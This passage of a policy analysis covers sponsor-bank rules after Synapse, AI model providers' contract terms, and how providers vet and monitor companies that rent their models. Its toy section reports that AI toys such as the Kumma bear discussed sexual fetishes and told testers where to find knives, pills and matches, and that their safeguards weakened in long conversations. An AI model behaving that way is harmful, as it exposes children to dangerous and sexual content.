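The FDIC's main response to Synapse was a proposed rule, *Recordkeeping for Custodial Accounts* (2024). It would apply to pooled accounts that customers could use to pay other people, for example by card or bank transfer. The bank would need a record of each owner, the owner's balance and the legal category of ownership, which affects how much insurance the owner gets. All banks would use the same file format, so that the FDIC could read the records quickly if a bank failed.

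The bank would have to reconcile these records with the account at the close of each business day. Small differences would be acceptable if they came from payments still in transit. When Synapse's ledger jumped by $85 million on 29 April 2024, a daily check would have alerted Evolve that evening, though it would not have explained the jump.

A bank could still let a middleware company keep the records, but only under several conditions:

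- The bank would need direct, continuous and unrestricted access to the records, even if the other company went bankrupt.
- It would need a backup plan, which might include its own copies of recent balances.
- Someone independent of the record-keeper would have to check the records periodically.
- The bank could not use a contract to pass on its responsibility for following the rule.

With recent copies of its own, Evolve would at least have had somewhere to start when it lost access to Synapse's dashboard.

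Hill voted for the proposal but thought it covered too much. The FDIC estimated that it could affect 600 to 1,100 banks, because a single qualifying account would bring a bank under the whole rule. Hill wanted a minimum threshold. He also objected to making a bank's chief executive or another top officer certify compliance each year, since this might make them liable for any wrong balance at any moment. FDIC staff had already dropped a requirement that every customer's balance be accurate every night, which Hill considered implausible for a bank with millions of end customers.

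The proposal also exempted accounts opened by securities brokers, on the grounds that brokers already have their own record-keeping rules. Read literally, the exemption would have covered the pooled accounts that Synapse's brokerage subsidiary held at AMG and other banks. AMG had about half of all the pooled money in May 2024.

Awrey objects that the proposal would bind only the banks. The proposal assumed that customer information starts at the bank, but the app or middleware company usually collects it and passes it on. These companies would have no duty to send the bank accurate records on time. The bank would also be responsible for building the technology, although the other companies are often better at it. Awrey would rather make these companies share liability for some losses.

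His point about incentives is a good one. Evolve already had Synapse's contractual promise to keep an accurate ledger, and a second promise might have been no more reliable. But the access and backup requirements would help a bank even if its partner had no incentive to behave well, because the bank would already have the data when something went wrong. A bank that could not get the data would have to refuse the business. A regulator could enforce that more easily than good behaviour at a company it may have no power to examine, though it would be hard on a small bank that depends on one large partner for its income.

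Awrey also objects that the rule would not meet customers' expectations, because deposit insurance would still pay out only when a bank fails. The FDIC made the same point about insurance in the proposal, but expected customers to get their money faster after a failure like Synapse's, because the banks would know whom to pay.

It is unclear what happened to the proposal. Shumaker reports that the FDIC withdrew it, but the FDIC's own documents do not support this. In March 2025 the FDIC withdrew three other proposals, on brokered deposits, corporate governance and changes in the control of banks, as PolicyRisk's *FDIC shelves brokered deposit and big bank rules* (2025) summarises. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, noted at the time in *New Administration Outlook* that the FDIC had neither withdrawn the record-keeping proposal nor indicated what it would do with it. A July 2025 withdrawal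 notice from the FDIC, *Parent Companies of Industrial Banks and Industrial Loan Companies*, is about a different subject.

The FDIC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* from autumn 2025 does not include the proposal among the key rules the agency planned for the following year. In February 2026 Awrey still could not tell whether the FDIC would adopt, change or abandon it. The proposal is best described as dormant. Whether it is dormant or abandoned makes no practical difference to a sponsor bank, because a proposed rule does not bind anyone.

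### Looser supervision since 2025

The FDIC has been easing supervision. Hill told the Senate in *Update from the Prudential Regulators* (2026) that the agency wanted examiners to spend more time on financial risks and less on process. Since September 2025, the FDIC can end an order when a bank has met the order's essential requirements, even if minor ones remain. It has also started closing older supervisory criticisms that don't fit the new approach.

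Some of the changes affect the kinds of problems in the earlier orders. Most banks with less than $3 billion in assets will now have a full consumer compliance examination only about every five or six years, with a review halfway through. An app company can appear, grow and fail in three years, so its whole life could fall between full examinations. The longer schedule is only for banks with good ratings, so a bank with known problems should not benefit.

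FDIC examiners have also stopped looking for disparate impact in lending, though they still check for other kinds of discrimination. Disparate impact occurs when a policy treats everyone alike on paper but disadvantages a protected group. It is an obvious concern for a bank like Cross River, whose partners use credit models, because a model can produce unequal results without anyone intending it.

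The 2023 guidance on third parties seems to have stayed in effect at least until early 2026. Awrey treated it as current in February, and Hill did not include it when he described withdrawn guidance to the Senate that month, which covered topics such as climate risk and risky corporate lending. The FDIC also plans to help small banks evaluate potential fintech partners. Mittal (2026), in *The FDIC's fintech certifications end where partnership risks begin*, welcomes this plan but warns that it cannot account for risks specific to a particular partnership. For example, a middleware company might pass every general test and still have a ledger that does not match a particular bank's.

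The largest change took effect on 2 November 2026. In a joint rule with the FDIC, the OCC (2026) defined an "unsafe or unsound practice" for the first time in regulation. The definition has two parts, and a bank's conduct must meet both:

1. It is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation.
2. It has materially harmed the bank's financial condition or, if it continues, is likely to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

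Horne's definition of an unsafe or unsound practice required only "possible consequences". The new rule requires likely consequences, measured by their effect on the bank or the insurance fund. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). Those standards are relevant to Evolve, which the Federal Reserve supervises.

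The OCC and FDIC argued that supervisors have limited time and should focus on the problems that cause banks to fail. They cited the March 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank and other banks with serious financial weaknesses. Critics replied that waiting until harm is likely often means acting too late, and that poor procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies answered that this did not match their experience. Examiners can still make nonbinding observations about weak procedures.

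Synapse is an awkward case for the new definition. Never checking a middleware company's ledger is plainly imprudent for a sponsor bank, so it meets the first part. Whether it meets the second depends on who would bear a shortfall. If the bank owes customers everything they deposited, an $85 million gap could be disastrous for a small bank. If it owes them only what is left in the pool, the customers take the loss and the bank may be fine. Evolve described itself as well capitalised throughout the crisis. A regulator could argue that lawsuits and departing partners would hurt the bank anyway, but that is harder to argue in advance.

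So the regulators' power to act against a bad ledger may now depend on a question that the Synapse litigation left open.

The rule affects money laundering cases less because it leaves violations of law as a separate basis for an order. A regulator can still act against a bank for breaking the Bank Secrecy Act without having to show that financial harm is likely. If the FDIC had adopted its record-keeping rule, regulators could also do this when a bank failed to reconcile its accounts, because that failure would break the law.

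## What do AI contracts make each party promise?

A sponsor bank's main duties come from the law, but much of the division of work in AI products comes from standard terms that the model providers write. Under these terms, the wrapper company must test its product, answer for its users and obey the laws that apply to its use of the model. The provider promises little about how well the model works. It covers claims over copyright and other intellectual property (IP), and usually limits its liability for other losses to about a year's fees.

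### What the wrapper company promises

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, require the customer, usually a wrapper company, to evaluate whether the model's answers suit its purpose and decide where a person should review them. OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 makes the customer "solely responsible" for all use of the answers and for judging whether they are accurate and appropriate.

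Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) made developers responsible for their use of generated content and for its use by anyone they shared it with. Google has since replaced that text, but according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, the version in force in October 2026 still makes the developer solely responsible for whatever the service does.

None of these clauses sets a standard for the testing, such as a minimum number of cases or a maximum error rate. A startup with a hiring tool could compare the rankings of paired applications that differ only in the applicant's age, or it could try a dozen applications and start selling if the results look good.

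The wrapper company is also responsible for what its users do. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold it responsible for all activity under its account, and OpenAI includes people who reach the model only through the wrapper company's product. AWS (2026) treats customers as having done anything they permit or help others to do with its services. An AWS customer who learns that an end user has broken the rules must cut off that user immediately. The wrapper company largely decides for itself how to screen users beforehand.

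Providers' rules on children vary. Google's 2024 terms barred developers from using Gemini in apps aimed at under-18s or likely to attract them, and Google still restricts the service to adult developers. OpenAI lets customers accept minors as users if a parent or guardian consents. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit exposing minors to graphic violence, promoting unhealthy dieting to them or engaging them in sexual roleplay. In March OpenAI also released ready-made safety policies for developers whose products teenagers use. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) notes that they are a starting point and do not guarantee safety, so the developer still has to work out what else its product needs.

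OpenAI forbids customers to automate high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas "without human review". These areas include employment, housing, credit, insurance and medicine. A startup that sells a hiring tool to a supermarket therefore cannot let the tool reject applicants by itself. But a recruiter at the supermarket would review the rejections, so the startup has promised OpenAI something that only another company's staff can do. The startup can require this review in its contract with the supermarket, or build the tool so that it cannot send a rejection until someone approves it.

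Anthropic's main terms leave the customer to decide when to use human review, and the customer also accepts further rules in a separate Usage Policy. Google bans clinical uses of the Gemini service. In October 2026, Google Cloud also extended its ban on high-risk activities to customers' AI agents, according to ConductAtlas.

In October 2025, OpenAI separately banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a guide by the law firm Baker Donelson for companies that use AI, treats the changes as essentially an attempt to limit liability for the model's answers. The November 2026 wording bans "building or offering AI tools" that give other people such advice without a professional, which more directly covers companies that build products on OpenAI's models. A startup that sells a legal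 advice app built on those models now needs to involve a lawyer.

The wrapper company must also find out which laws apply to its industry. Anthropic takes responsibility for complying with the laws on providing its service and leaves the customer to comply with the laws on using it. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make the customer responsible for complying with the law in any medical use, and state that the services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A startup whose software summarises doctors' visits therefore has to work out whether it is selling a medical device.

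### What the provider promises

Anthropic and AWS provide their services "as is", and Anthropic expressly does not promise that the model's answers are accurate, complete or error-free. OpenAI promises slightly more, namely that its service will work broadly as its documentation describes, but it does not guarantee that answers will be accurate or that it will correct defects.

The providers make firmer promises about data. Anthropic agrees not to train its models on business customers' content, and OpenAI agrees not to do so unless the customer consents. OpenAI will also give customers an independent audit report once a year if they ask. The report covers OpenAI's security, so it would not help a startup find out whether the model treats older applicants fairly.

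The most valuable promise is the indemnity for IP claims. If someone sues a paying customer, claiming that the model's training data or output infringed their copyright, Anthropic will defend the customer and pay the judgment. OpenAI covers claims over output for customers who build on its models, and Google Cloud advertises indemnities for training data and output.

These indemnities have exceptions that matter to wrapper companies, whose products combine a model with other software. OpenAI does not cover output that the customer has modified, combined with other companies' products, or produced without using the relevant safety features. Anthropic also excludes claims to the extent that they arise from combining its service with someone else's technology. Anthropic's wording should still protect a wrapper company when the model alone caused the infringement, but the company may have to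 argue about which part caused it.

The protection also depends on which model a company rents and where. AWS defends customers against claims over the output of its own AI, such as its Nova models, with no cap on the cost. It classes other companies' models on Bedrock as "Third-Party Content". According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic itself sells Claude there under its own terms, so a customer would seek indemnity from Anthropic. AWS sells Alibaba's Qwen models directly, but its May 2026 terms did not include Qwen among the AI services whose output it promised to defend.

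Similarly, the list that Google Cloud (2026) published in April covers only generally available versions of Google's own models. But Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* let companies use some preview models commercially, including Gemini 3 Flash. A startup could therefore be selling a product built on a model that the indemnity does not yet cover.

None of these indemnities covers discrimination, physical injury or bad financial advice. For those claims, the customer is more likely to owe the provider an indemnity:

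| Company | Claims it covers for the customer | Claims the customer covers for it | Cap on its other liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | IP claims over the model, its training data or its output | Claims over the customer's inputs, or over use that breaks Anthropic's usage rules | Fees from the past 12 months |
| OpenAI | IP claims over the service or its output | Claims over the customer's application or content, or over use that breaks the agreement | Fees from the past 12 months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
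| AWS | IP claims over its services and its own AI's output | Claims over any use of the services by the customer or its end users | Fees from the past 12 months for the service involved |

The OpenAI row is based on the May 2025 agreement. ConductAtlas reports that the version dated January 2026 keeps the 12-month cap and still excludes indirect losses such as lost profits. Google sets its cap in separate general terms.

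The caps limit what either side owes the other, but they don't apply to the indemnities, and the customer's indemnity is broader than OpenAI's. OpenAI promises to cover IP claims, while its customer promises to cover any claim related to the customer's application.

### Terms passed down the chain

A wrapper company that has accepted these terms has good reason to pass them on to its customers. *Additional AI Terms* (2026), from the business software company Hyland, makes AI models supplied through Bedrock subject to AWS's terms and each model's own terms. If a Hyland product ran on Claude, the customer would have to follow a link from Hyland to AWS, read Anthropic's terms there, and find the Usage Policy those terms include.

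IPsoft, which sells AI features as part of a cloud service, also requires its customers to follow other companies' terms. It does not test or verify the output and tells customers to check it themselves. It also does not cover IP claims over the output. A model provider's copyright indemnity may therefore protect the wrapper company but not its business customers, even though both must follow the provider's rules.

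Two vendors are too few to show what the whole industry does, but other vendors have the same incentive. A startup that has promised to cover OpenAI for claims about its application will want its own customers to cover the startup.

End users mostly receive warnings. Anthropic requires its customers to tell users not to rely on the model's factual statements without checking them. The technology lawyer Brenda Leong argues in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* that people have some responsibility to understand that a chatbot is not their lawyer or doctor. This is fair to someone who types a question and reads the answer, but it doesn't help a job applicant assessed by a tool they never see.

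People who use a provider's own products also take on responsibilities. ConductAtlas summarises OpenAI's consumer terms as requiring users to cover costs arising from their content or policy violations. For features that let the AI act on a user's behalf, OpenAI makes the user responsible for supervising the AI and for what it does.

### A $5 million loss

Suppose a startup pays a model provider $50,000 a year and builds a hiring tool. A supermarket chain pays the startup $200,000 a year for the tool. Each contract caps the supplier's liability at a year's fees, and neither the startup nor the supermarket has agreed to indemnify the other. The tool wrongly marks down older applicants, who lose a total of $5 million.

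The table assumes that a court orders one company to pay the applicants in full, that every company can afford its share, and that each contract claim succeeds up to its cap. The last row uses the customer indemnity in OpenAI's agreement.

| Applicants win $5 million from | Claims under the contracts | Provider bears | Startup bears | Supermarket bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket | $200,000 from the startup, which recovers $50,000 from the provider | $50,000 | $150,000 | $4.8 million |
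| Startup | $50,000 from the provider | $50,000 | $4.95 million | $0 |
| Provider | $5 million from the startup | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

The startup can recover at most 1% of the loss from the provider and may get nothing. It would have to show that the provider broke a promise, which is difficult when the provider rented out the model "as is". The provider could also argue that the startup's payment to the applicants is an indirect loss, which the terms exclude.

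In the last row, the startup would owe the provider $5 million plus reasonable legal fees, which is at least 100 times the most it could recover from the provider. Anthropic's customers have promised less and would have to indemnify Anthropic only if the claim concerned their inputs or a breach of the usage rules, although Anthropic might argue that the job applications were inputs.

If the $5 million claim were about copyright in the model's output, the provider would instead pay all of it, unless one of the exceptions applied.

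A startup that spends $50,000 a year on its model probably does not have $5 million. If it goes bankrupt, its indemnity may be worth no more to the provider than Synapse's promise to keep accurate records was to Evolve. If the applicants sued only the startup, they would also go largely unpaid.

A powerful customer can get better terms. The version of OpenAI's agreement that the US government approved for its own purchases in April 2026 removes the customer's promise to indemnify OpenAI. It also lifts the cap on liability for injury or death caused by OpenAI's negligence. This is partly because US agencies generally cannot legally promise open-ended indemnities. Even so, OpenAI was willing to accept more risk for a large buyer, while a small startup usually accepts the standard version without negotiating.

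### What these clauses cannot do

The rejected applicants did not sign these contracts, so if a court finds that a company owes them $5 million, a cap in that company's contract with someone else does not reduce the sum. Anthropic's cap covers negligence and product liability, but only between Anthropic and its customer. Liability law determines which companies the applicants could successfully sue.

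The contracts also cannot cancel a legal duty, so the supermarket must obey discrimination law even if the startup has promised that its tool is fair. Anthropic's and AWS's terms allow for this by limiting each provider's liability only as far as the law permits.

### Who can prevent the harm

Providers defend these terms by arguing that only the customer knows what it is using the model for. The same model might rank job applicants, summarise a doctor's notes and write advertisements within a minute, and a mistake that is harmless in one product could be serious in another. When a wrapper company rents the model through Bedrock, the provider may not see the messages. Price is another reason for the terms, because a provider would need a year's fees from 100 customers like the startup to pay for one $5 million loss. Anthropic calls its limits on liability an "essential basis of the bargain".

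The objection is that the customer cannot inspect or fix the model. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid reverse engineering, and AWS forbids customers to extract a model's inner workings. OpenAI's usage policies also ban "unsolicited safety testing" but allow evaluation and benchmarking, so a startup can presumably test its own product. It is unclear how far the startup may probe the underlying model.

The model can also change after the startup has tested it. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI notifies customers, who then have five business days to decide whether to end the contract. An update that lowered older applicants' rankings without removing any features might not require a notice.

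The providers are right that the startup is in the best position to test a hiring tool. It can find age bias by comparing pairs of applications, without looking inside the model, and then add a check, switch to another model or stop selling the tool. Their argument is weaker when the fault is in the model. The startup cannot repair it, and other wrapper companies may be selling products with the same fault, which the provider could correct for all of them. Its reputation and the risk of lawsuits from outsiders give it reasons to do so, but its contract with this startup exposes it to at most another $50,000.

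## Who vets the companies that rent a model, and who watches their products?

Wrapper companies mostly vet themselves. In a test published in March 2026, a consumer group posed as a toymaker and signed up with five model providers, and only Anthropic asked whether children would use the product. Providers scan the messages they receive and can suspend a customer, but they often cannot tell what a product is for or who is using it. In the best-known failure, people found the fault in a talking teddy bear by buying the toy and talking to it.

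### The teddy bear

FoloToy, a Singapore company, sells Kumma, a $99 stuffed bear with a microphone and speaker inside. A child holds down a button in the bear's paw and speaks, and a rented model produces the answer. In 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), an American consumer group, bought Kumma and three other AI toys for its yearly report on toy safety.

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of three toys: a stuffed rocket from Curio, a small robot called Miko 3, and Kumma. A fourth toy could not hold an internet connection, so the researchers left it out. They asked each toy about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, first at the start of a conversation and then in conversations lasting from ten minutes to an hour. No children took part. The toys did not always give the same answer to the same question, so the published answers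 are examples and cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

Early in a conversation, all three toys mostly dodged questions about sex and drugs, although Kumma tended to give some information first. In longer conversations, Kumma discussed sexual fetishes in detail, asked which would be the most fun to explore, and introduced sexual themes that the researchers had not mentioned. It also told them where to look for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. In both cases the bear was using its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

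Kumma's step-by-step instructions for lighting a match came from a different model. FoloToy let owners choose a model on a website, and the researchers had switched the bear to Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. News reports often treated the two findings as one. NPR's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025), for example, linked OpenAI's response to advice on lighting matches. OpenAI had little chance of catching that conversation because Mistral's model produced the answers, and only FoloToy could see everything its bear told people.

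PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025, and within days OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules on protecting minors. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children Terrible Things* that FoloToy had first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but then halted sales of all its toys and announced a safety audit. FoloToy resumed sales on 24 November, after what it called "a full week of rigorous review".

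It is hard to establish which model the bear used after that. Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back on the Market* quoted FoloToy's website as still advertising GPT-4o. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reported that the page where owners choose a model listed two versions of the newer GPT-5.1. Neither OpenAI nor FoloToy had confirmed that FoloToy had its access back, so that headline went further than the evidence. AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reported that by 27 November FoloToy's website named a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Naming the platform does not necessarily identify the model.

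In March 2026 FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. FoloToy may have advertised a model it did not have, opened a new account under another name, used one of the models that OpenAI lets anyone download, or gotten access through a reseller. OpenAI could probably have ruled out some of these explanations, but it did not clarify the matter publicly. Kumma's models are known with confidence only for the period before the suspension, when it used GPT-4o by default and Mistral Large if the owner selected it.

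In *Building AI Toys for Families*, FoloToy stresses that it chose to stop selling the bear and that no regulator required the pause. This is true but incomplete, since OpenAI had also taken away the bear's default model. FoloToy tightened its rules on topics and added safeguards that owners cannot change. PIRG then tested Kumma again and found it "better behaved".

A week's work therefore seems to have improved the bear considerably, and FoloToy could have done that work before selling it. A year later, other toymakers were still selling toys without fixing such problems first. PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its November 2026 report, and two, a panda and a bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) adds that the $120 panda listed ten places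 to look for knives and explained how to light a match. As with Kumma, the safeguards weakened as conversations went on.

Like PIRG, Common Sense Media found evidence of a wider problem. In its own tests of AI toys, it judged 27% of the outputs unsuitable for children (*AI Risk Assessment*, 2026).

### Signing up as a toymaker

After testing the toys, PIRG's researchers invented a company for a report called *Not for Kids. Found in Toys* and applied to OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic for developer access. According to da Costa, in *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, they named the company "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", which made it clear that they planned to make AI toys.

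Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that four of five model providers asked researchers no substantive questions and wanted only basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. The fifth, Anthropic, asked how they intended to use its models and whether the product was for minors. The researchers then built a chatbot simulating a talking teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

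The providers are stricter about their own chatbots. OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from using them, and Anthropic sets the minimum age at 18. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote both PIRG reports, argues that a company with no child-safe chatbot of its own should not let anyone with a credit card build a chatbot for children on the same technology.

The test measured only what happened at sign-up. It involved one application to each provider, so it cannot show how they treat large customers or whether their practices have changed since. The bears were simulations, so the test provides little evidence of whether a provider would have noticed a real toy holding thousands of conversations with children.

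Anthropic's question about children is also weaker than a check, because a toymaker can lie. Still, the provider can watch a customer more closely if it says yes, and has a simple reason to close the account later if the answer turns out to be false. Most careless companies probably don't plan to deceive anyone, and the question might at least prompt them to read the rules.

OpenAI told PIRG in reply that all developers must follow its policies on minors, that it runs classifiers on their traffic, and that it acts against those who break the rules. These measures apply after a customer has signed up, but Cross was complaining about what OpenAI does before then. She told Landymore that in OpenAI's place she would at least want a list of everyone planning to make a product for children.

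Bank regulators demanded something similar when they made Sutton list its third-party relationships. A sponsor bank must also check its customers by law, while model providers mostly decide for themselves how much to ask theirs.

A ban does not help much if nobody checks for violations. Google forbids developers from putting its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five AI toys whose sellers claimed to use Gemini. Some of these claims could be false, as FoloToy's may have been. Google could check by comparing the sellers' names with its customer records, which PIRG could not do.

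Outsiders often cannot find out which provider to complain to. Murray and colleagues had to read the fine print to learn that Curio might send children's information to the AI companies OpenAI and Perplexity, and they could not establish which models its toy used. Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* describes a letter from 67 organisations and 42 individuals asking toymakers to disclose their models, their safeguards and how they test them.

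US law requires independent testing of children's products, but the tests were designed for hazards such as lead and small parts. In November 2025, Cross described AI toys as "still practically unregulated". Privacy law does apply to them, and it requires a company to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's data. FoloToy's bear worked without anyone asking for that consent.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this law, ordered OpenAI and six other companies in September 2025 to report on how their chatbots may affect children and teenagers. In March 2026, two senators asked the FTC to investigate whether Mattel and other toy companies were marketing unsuitable AI toys to parents, according to *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children from Risky, Age-Inappropriate AI Toys* (2026), from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office.

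### How a provider monitors a customer

Once a customer has signed up, the provider monitors it mainly through its traffic. When a wrapper company rents a model directly, each request includes a key that identifies its account, the company's standing instructions, the user's message and usually the earlier conversation, which the model needs for context. If FoloToy's instructions described a teddy bear talking to a child, OpenAI received that description with every request.

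Staff cannot read every message, so providers use classifiers, programs that score text for signs of prohibited content. A classifier can block a message immediately or flag it for later review. But even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms when real violations are rare.

Suppose a provider handles a million messages a day and 100 of them break its rules. Its classifier flags 95% of the bad messages and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others:

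*genuine flags = 100 × 0.95 = 95*

*false flags = 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000*

*share of flags that are genuine = 95 ÷ 5,095 ≈ 1.9%*

At two minutes per flag, reviewers would need about 170 hours to read one day's flags, and they would spend more than 98% of that time on harmless messages. The provider could make the classifier less sensitive, but then it would miss more harmful messages.

Grouping the flags by account helps because one flagged message could easily be a mistake, but 50 from the same small customer in a week probably deserve a look. A reviewer can then read the standing instructions and some of the conversations, ask the customer for an explanation, and decide whether to suspend the account. This works better for a busy account than for one running a new toy with a few hundred owners, where the worst conversations might produce only a handful of flags.

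The reviewer also has to know what the product is. A description of a sexual fetish might be acceptable in an app for adult fiction, so a classifier that ignores context would either flag the fiction app constantly or miss the same description coming from the toy bear. This is another reason to ask customers when they sign up whether children will use their product. If OpenAI knew that a customer made toys, it could apply a stricter threshold to that account.

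A reviewer can look back only as far as the stored logs go. If a parent complains in March about a conversation in January, a 30-day log no longer contains it. Where AWS stores nothing, as with Claude Opus 4.8, an automated check can still block a message in transit, but nobody at AWS can read the conversation later. The provider would then have to rely on the wrapper company's records, if the company kept any.

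Suspension is the strongest penalty, and it can affect people who did nothing wrong. A toy that depends on one model may stop talking the day the provider closes the account. Owners of Moxie, an $800 companion robot, faced this risk when its maker lost its funding and closed suddenly. A clinic that uses a suspended company's software to summarise doctors' visits would have a more serious problem. Evolve's regulator seems to have worried about sudden exits too, since it required the bank to get approval before dropping an app partner.

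For FoloToy the penalty was fairly mild. Its toys could run on several companies' models, so it could lose OpenAI without losing the product. The same flexibility protects honest wrapper companies from outages and price rises, but it also means one provider's suspension cannot take a dangerous product off the market. The next provider may not know about the suspension, and most providers in PIRG's sign-up test would not have asked.

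### What the provider cannot see

A model provider usually does not know who is speaking. Curio's toy, for example, uses an outside service to turn a child's speech into text. If only the text reaches the model, the provider cannot hear that the speaker sounds about five. Curio and Miko let parents enter a child's age in an app, but the provider learns the age only if the toymaker passes it on.

The model provider also does not know what happens to the model's answer. A list of ranked job applicants looks much the same whether a recruiter reads all forty applications or the software immediately rejects the bottom thirty. OpenAI requires human review of such decisions, but its logs may contain no record of that review.

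Some traffic never reaches the provider, as with Claude on Bedrock. AWS can monitor those messages, but Anthropic, which knows the model best, then depends on AWS to notice problems. If a wrapper company runs a downloaded model on its own computers, there may be nobody outside the company watching.

Resellers make it harder for a provider to know who its customers are. A reseller can open an account and pass many other companies' messages through it, so the provider sees one customer with an unusual mix of traffic. If the provider suspends the account, it may cut off honest companies along with the one that broke the rules, while the reseller opens another account and continues.

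Some resellers have the provider's permission and check their own customers, but others resell access illicitly. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold model access, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*.

Providers can also miss problems when a product uses several models, because each provider sees only the conversations sent to its own. One might receive the question about matches and another the conversation about sex, and each might see a single odd exchange from a toy that otherwise seemed harmless. The toymaker could connect the two exchanges if it kept records of both.

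### What the wrapper company and its customers can see

The wrapper company knows what it is selling. It writes the standing instructions, chooses the model, and can test the finished product as a customer would use it. It also receives the complaints and refund requests.

The choices of the company renting a model can make a large difference even when the underlying model is the same. In *AI Teddy Bears*, an online account, a hobbyist describes spending an hour trying PIRG's questions on Witpaw, another talking bear that used GPT-4o. Witpaw refused most of them. This was one person testing one toy, and the model may have changed since PIRG's tests, but the result is hard to explain if GPT-4o alone was to blame for Kumma's answers.

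In PIRG's comparison, Curio's rocket and Miko 3 performed better than Kumma, though both also appeared to rely partly on OpenAI's technology. Miko 3 remembered very little from one question to the next, which made it a duller companion but also made its conversations less likely to drift. It still said where to find matches when its user's age was set to five, and a New York Times reporter's friend had coaxed another Curio toy into saying where to find knives and guns.

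The wrapper company may have little reason to test its product. Hours of testing cost money, and a toy bear that chats freely may be more fun and sell better. FoloToy could have held the same conversations with its bear that PIRG later held, but it either did not hold them or did not act on what it found.

Parents could monitor some of the toys themselves. Curio gave them full transcripts, which it kept for 90 days and PIRG found reasonably accurate. Miko gave only summaries. In one week these showed 19 minutes of use, when the researchers had used the robot for more than an hour. FoloToy advertised a dashboard for monitoring a child's experience, but PIRG found it gave parents no information about how the child used the bear. None of the three toys automatically alerted a parent when a worrying subject came up.

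In a business product, the deployer is often the only company that can see the results. The supermarket knows which applicants it rejected and whom it eventually hired. It may also know their ages, in which case it can check whether the hiring tool rejects older people more often. The startup that built the tool can test it with invented applications but may never learn what happened to the real applicants. The model provider might see only thousands of ordinary-looking rankings.

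An unfair ranking also contains no offensive words for a classifier to catch. A provider can check a toy's answers for sexual content one conversation at a time, but detecting age bias requires comparing many applicants. The supermarket's hiring records are therefore more useful than the provider's logs for finding this kind of harm.

### Should providers watch more closely?

Privacy is the strongest reason for caution. The messages may contain a patient's symptoms, a job applicant's history or a child's secrets, and those people may not know that the model provider exists. Murray and colleagues warn that the more children's data companies collect, keep and share, the more likely it is to end up with criminals. PIRG therefore wants companies to store less of what children say to AI toys. But it also wants model providers to take more responsibility for those toys, which would be easier with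 longer logs.

Wrapper companies also have business secrets to protect. Their standing instructions may have taken months to develop, and the model provider may sell a competing product. A provider can require monitoring without doing it itself, as shown when Bedrock's terms for Claude Fable 5 changed to move the reviewing from Anthropic to AWS. Customers still have to trust someone with their messages, but it doesn't have to be a competitor.

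Human review is also slow, as the false alarms in the example above suggest, and a long application process would burden thousands of harmless startups to catch a few careless ones. A small company that wants to summarise invoices should probably be able to start in 15 minutes.

These are good arguments against reading everyone's messages and keeping them for years, but much weaker ones against asking a new customer what it plans to build. Anthropic already asks this, and doing so exposes no user's conversation. Providers could then save the slower checks for products aimed at children or used in decisions about people's jobs and health. Some companies would lie to avoid these checks, and a reseller might not know the answer, so the provider would still need its classifiers.

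A provider can also test the product from the outside. PIRG found Kumma's faults by buying the bear for $99 and talking to it for up to an hour at a time, without access to OpenAI's logs or FoloToy's instructions. OpenAI could do the same with toys that advertise its models, though it could not buy and test every product. A hiring tool sold only to large employers would be harder to obtain, but OpenAI could require the maker to provide a test account.

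## Which company must comply under the EU AI Act?

Under the EU AI Act, the company that sells an AI product under its own name usually has most of the duties, even if it rented the model. The model provider has fewer duties, which include telling the seller what the model can and cannot do, and the organisation that uses the product also has some. This is nearly the opposite of the US banking rules, which put the main duties on the bank that supplies the rented core. The Act's rules for hiring tools and other high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, and a startup has no sure way of getting all the information it will need to follow them.

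### What applies when

The Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the new dates. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives a transitional date for marking AI-generated content.

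| Date | What starts to apply |
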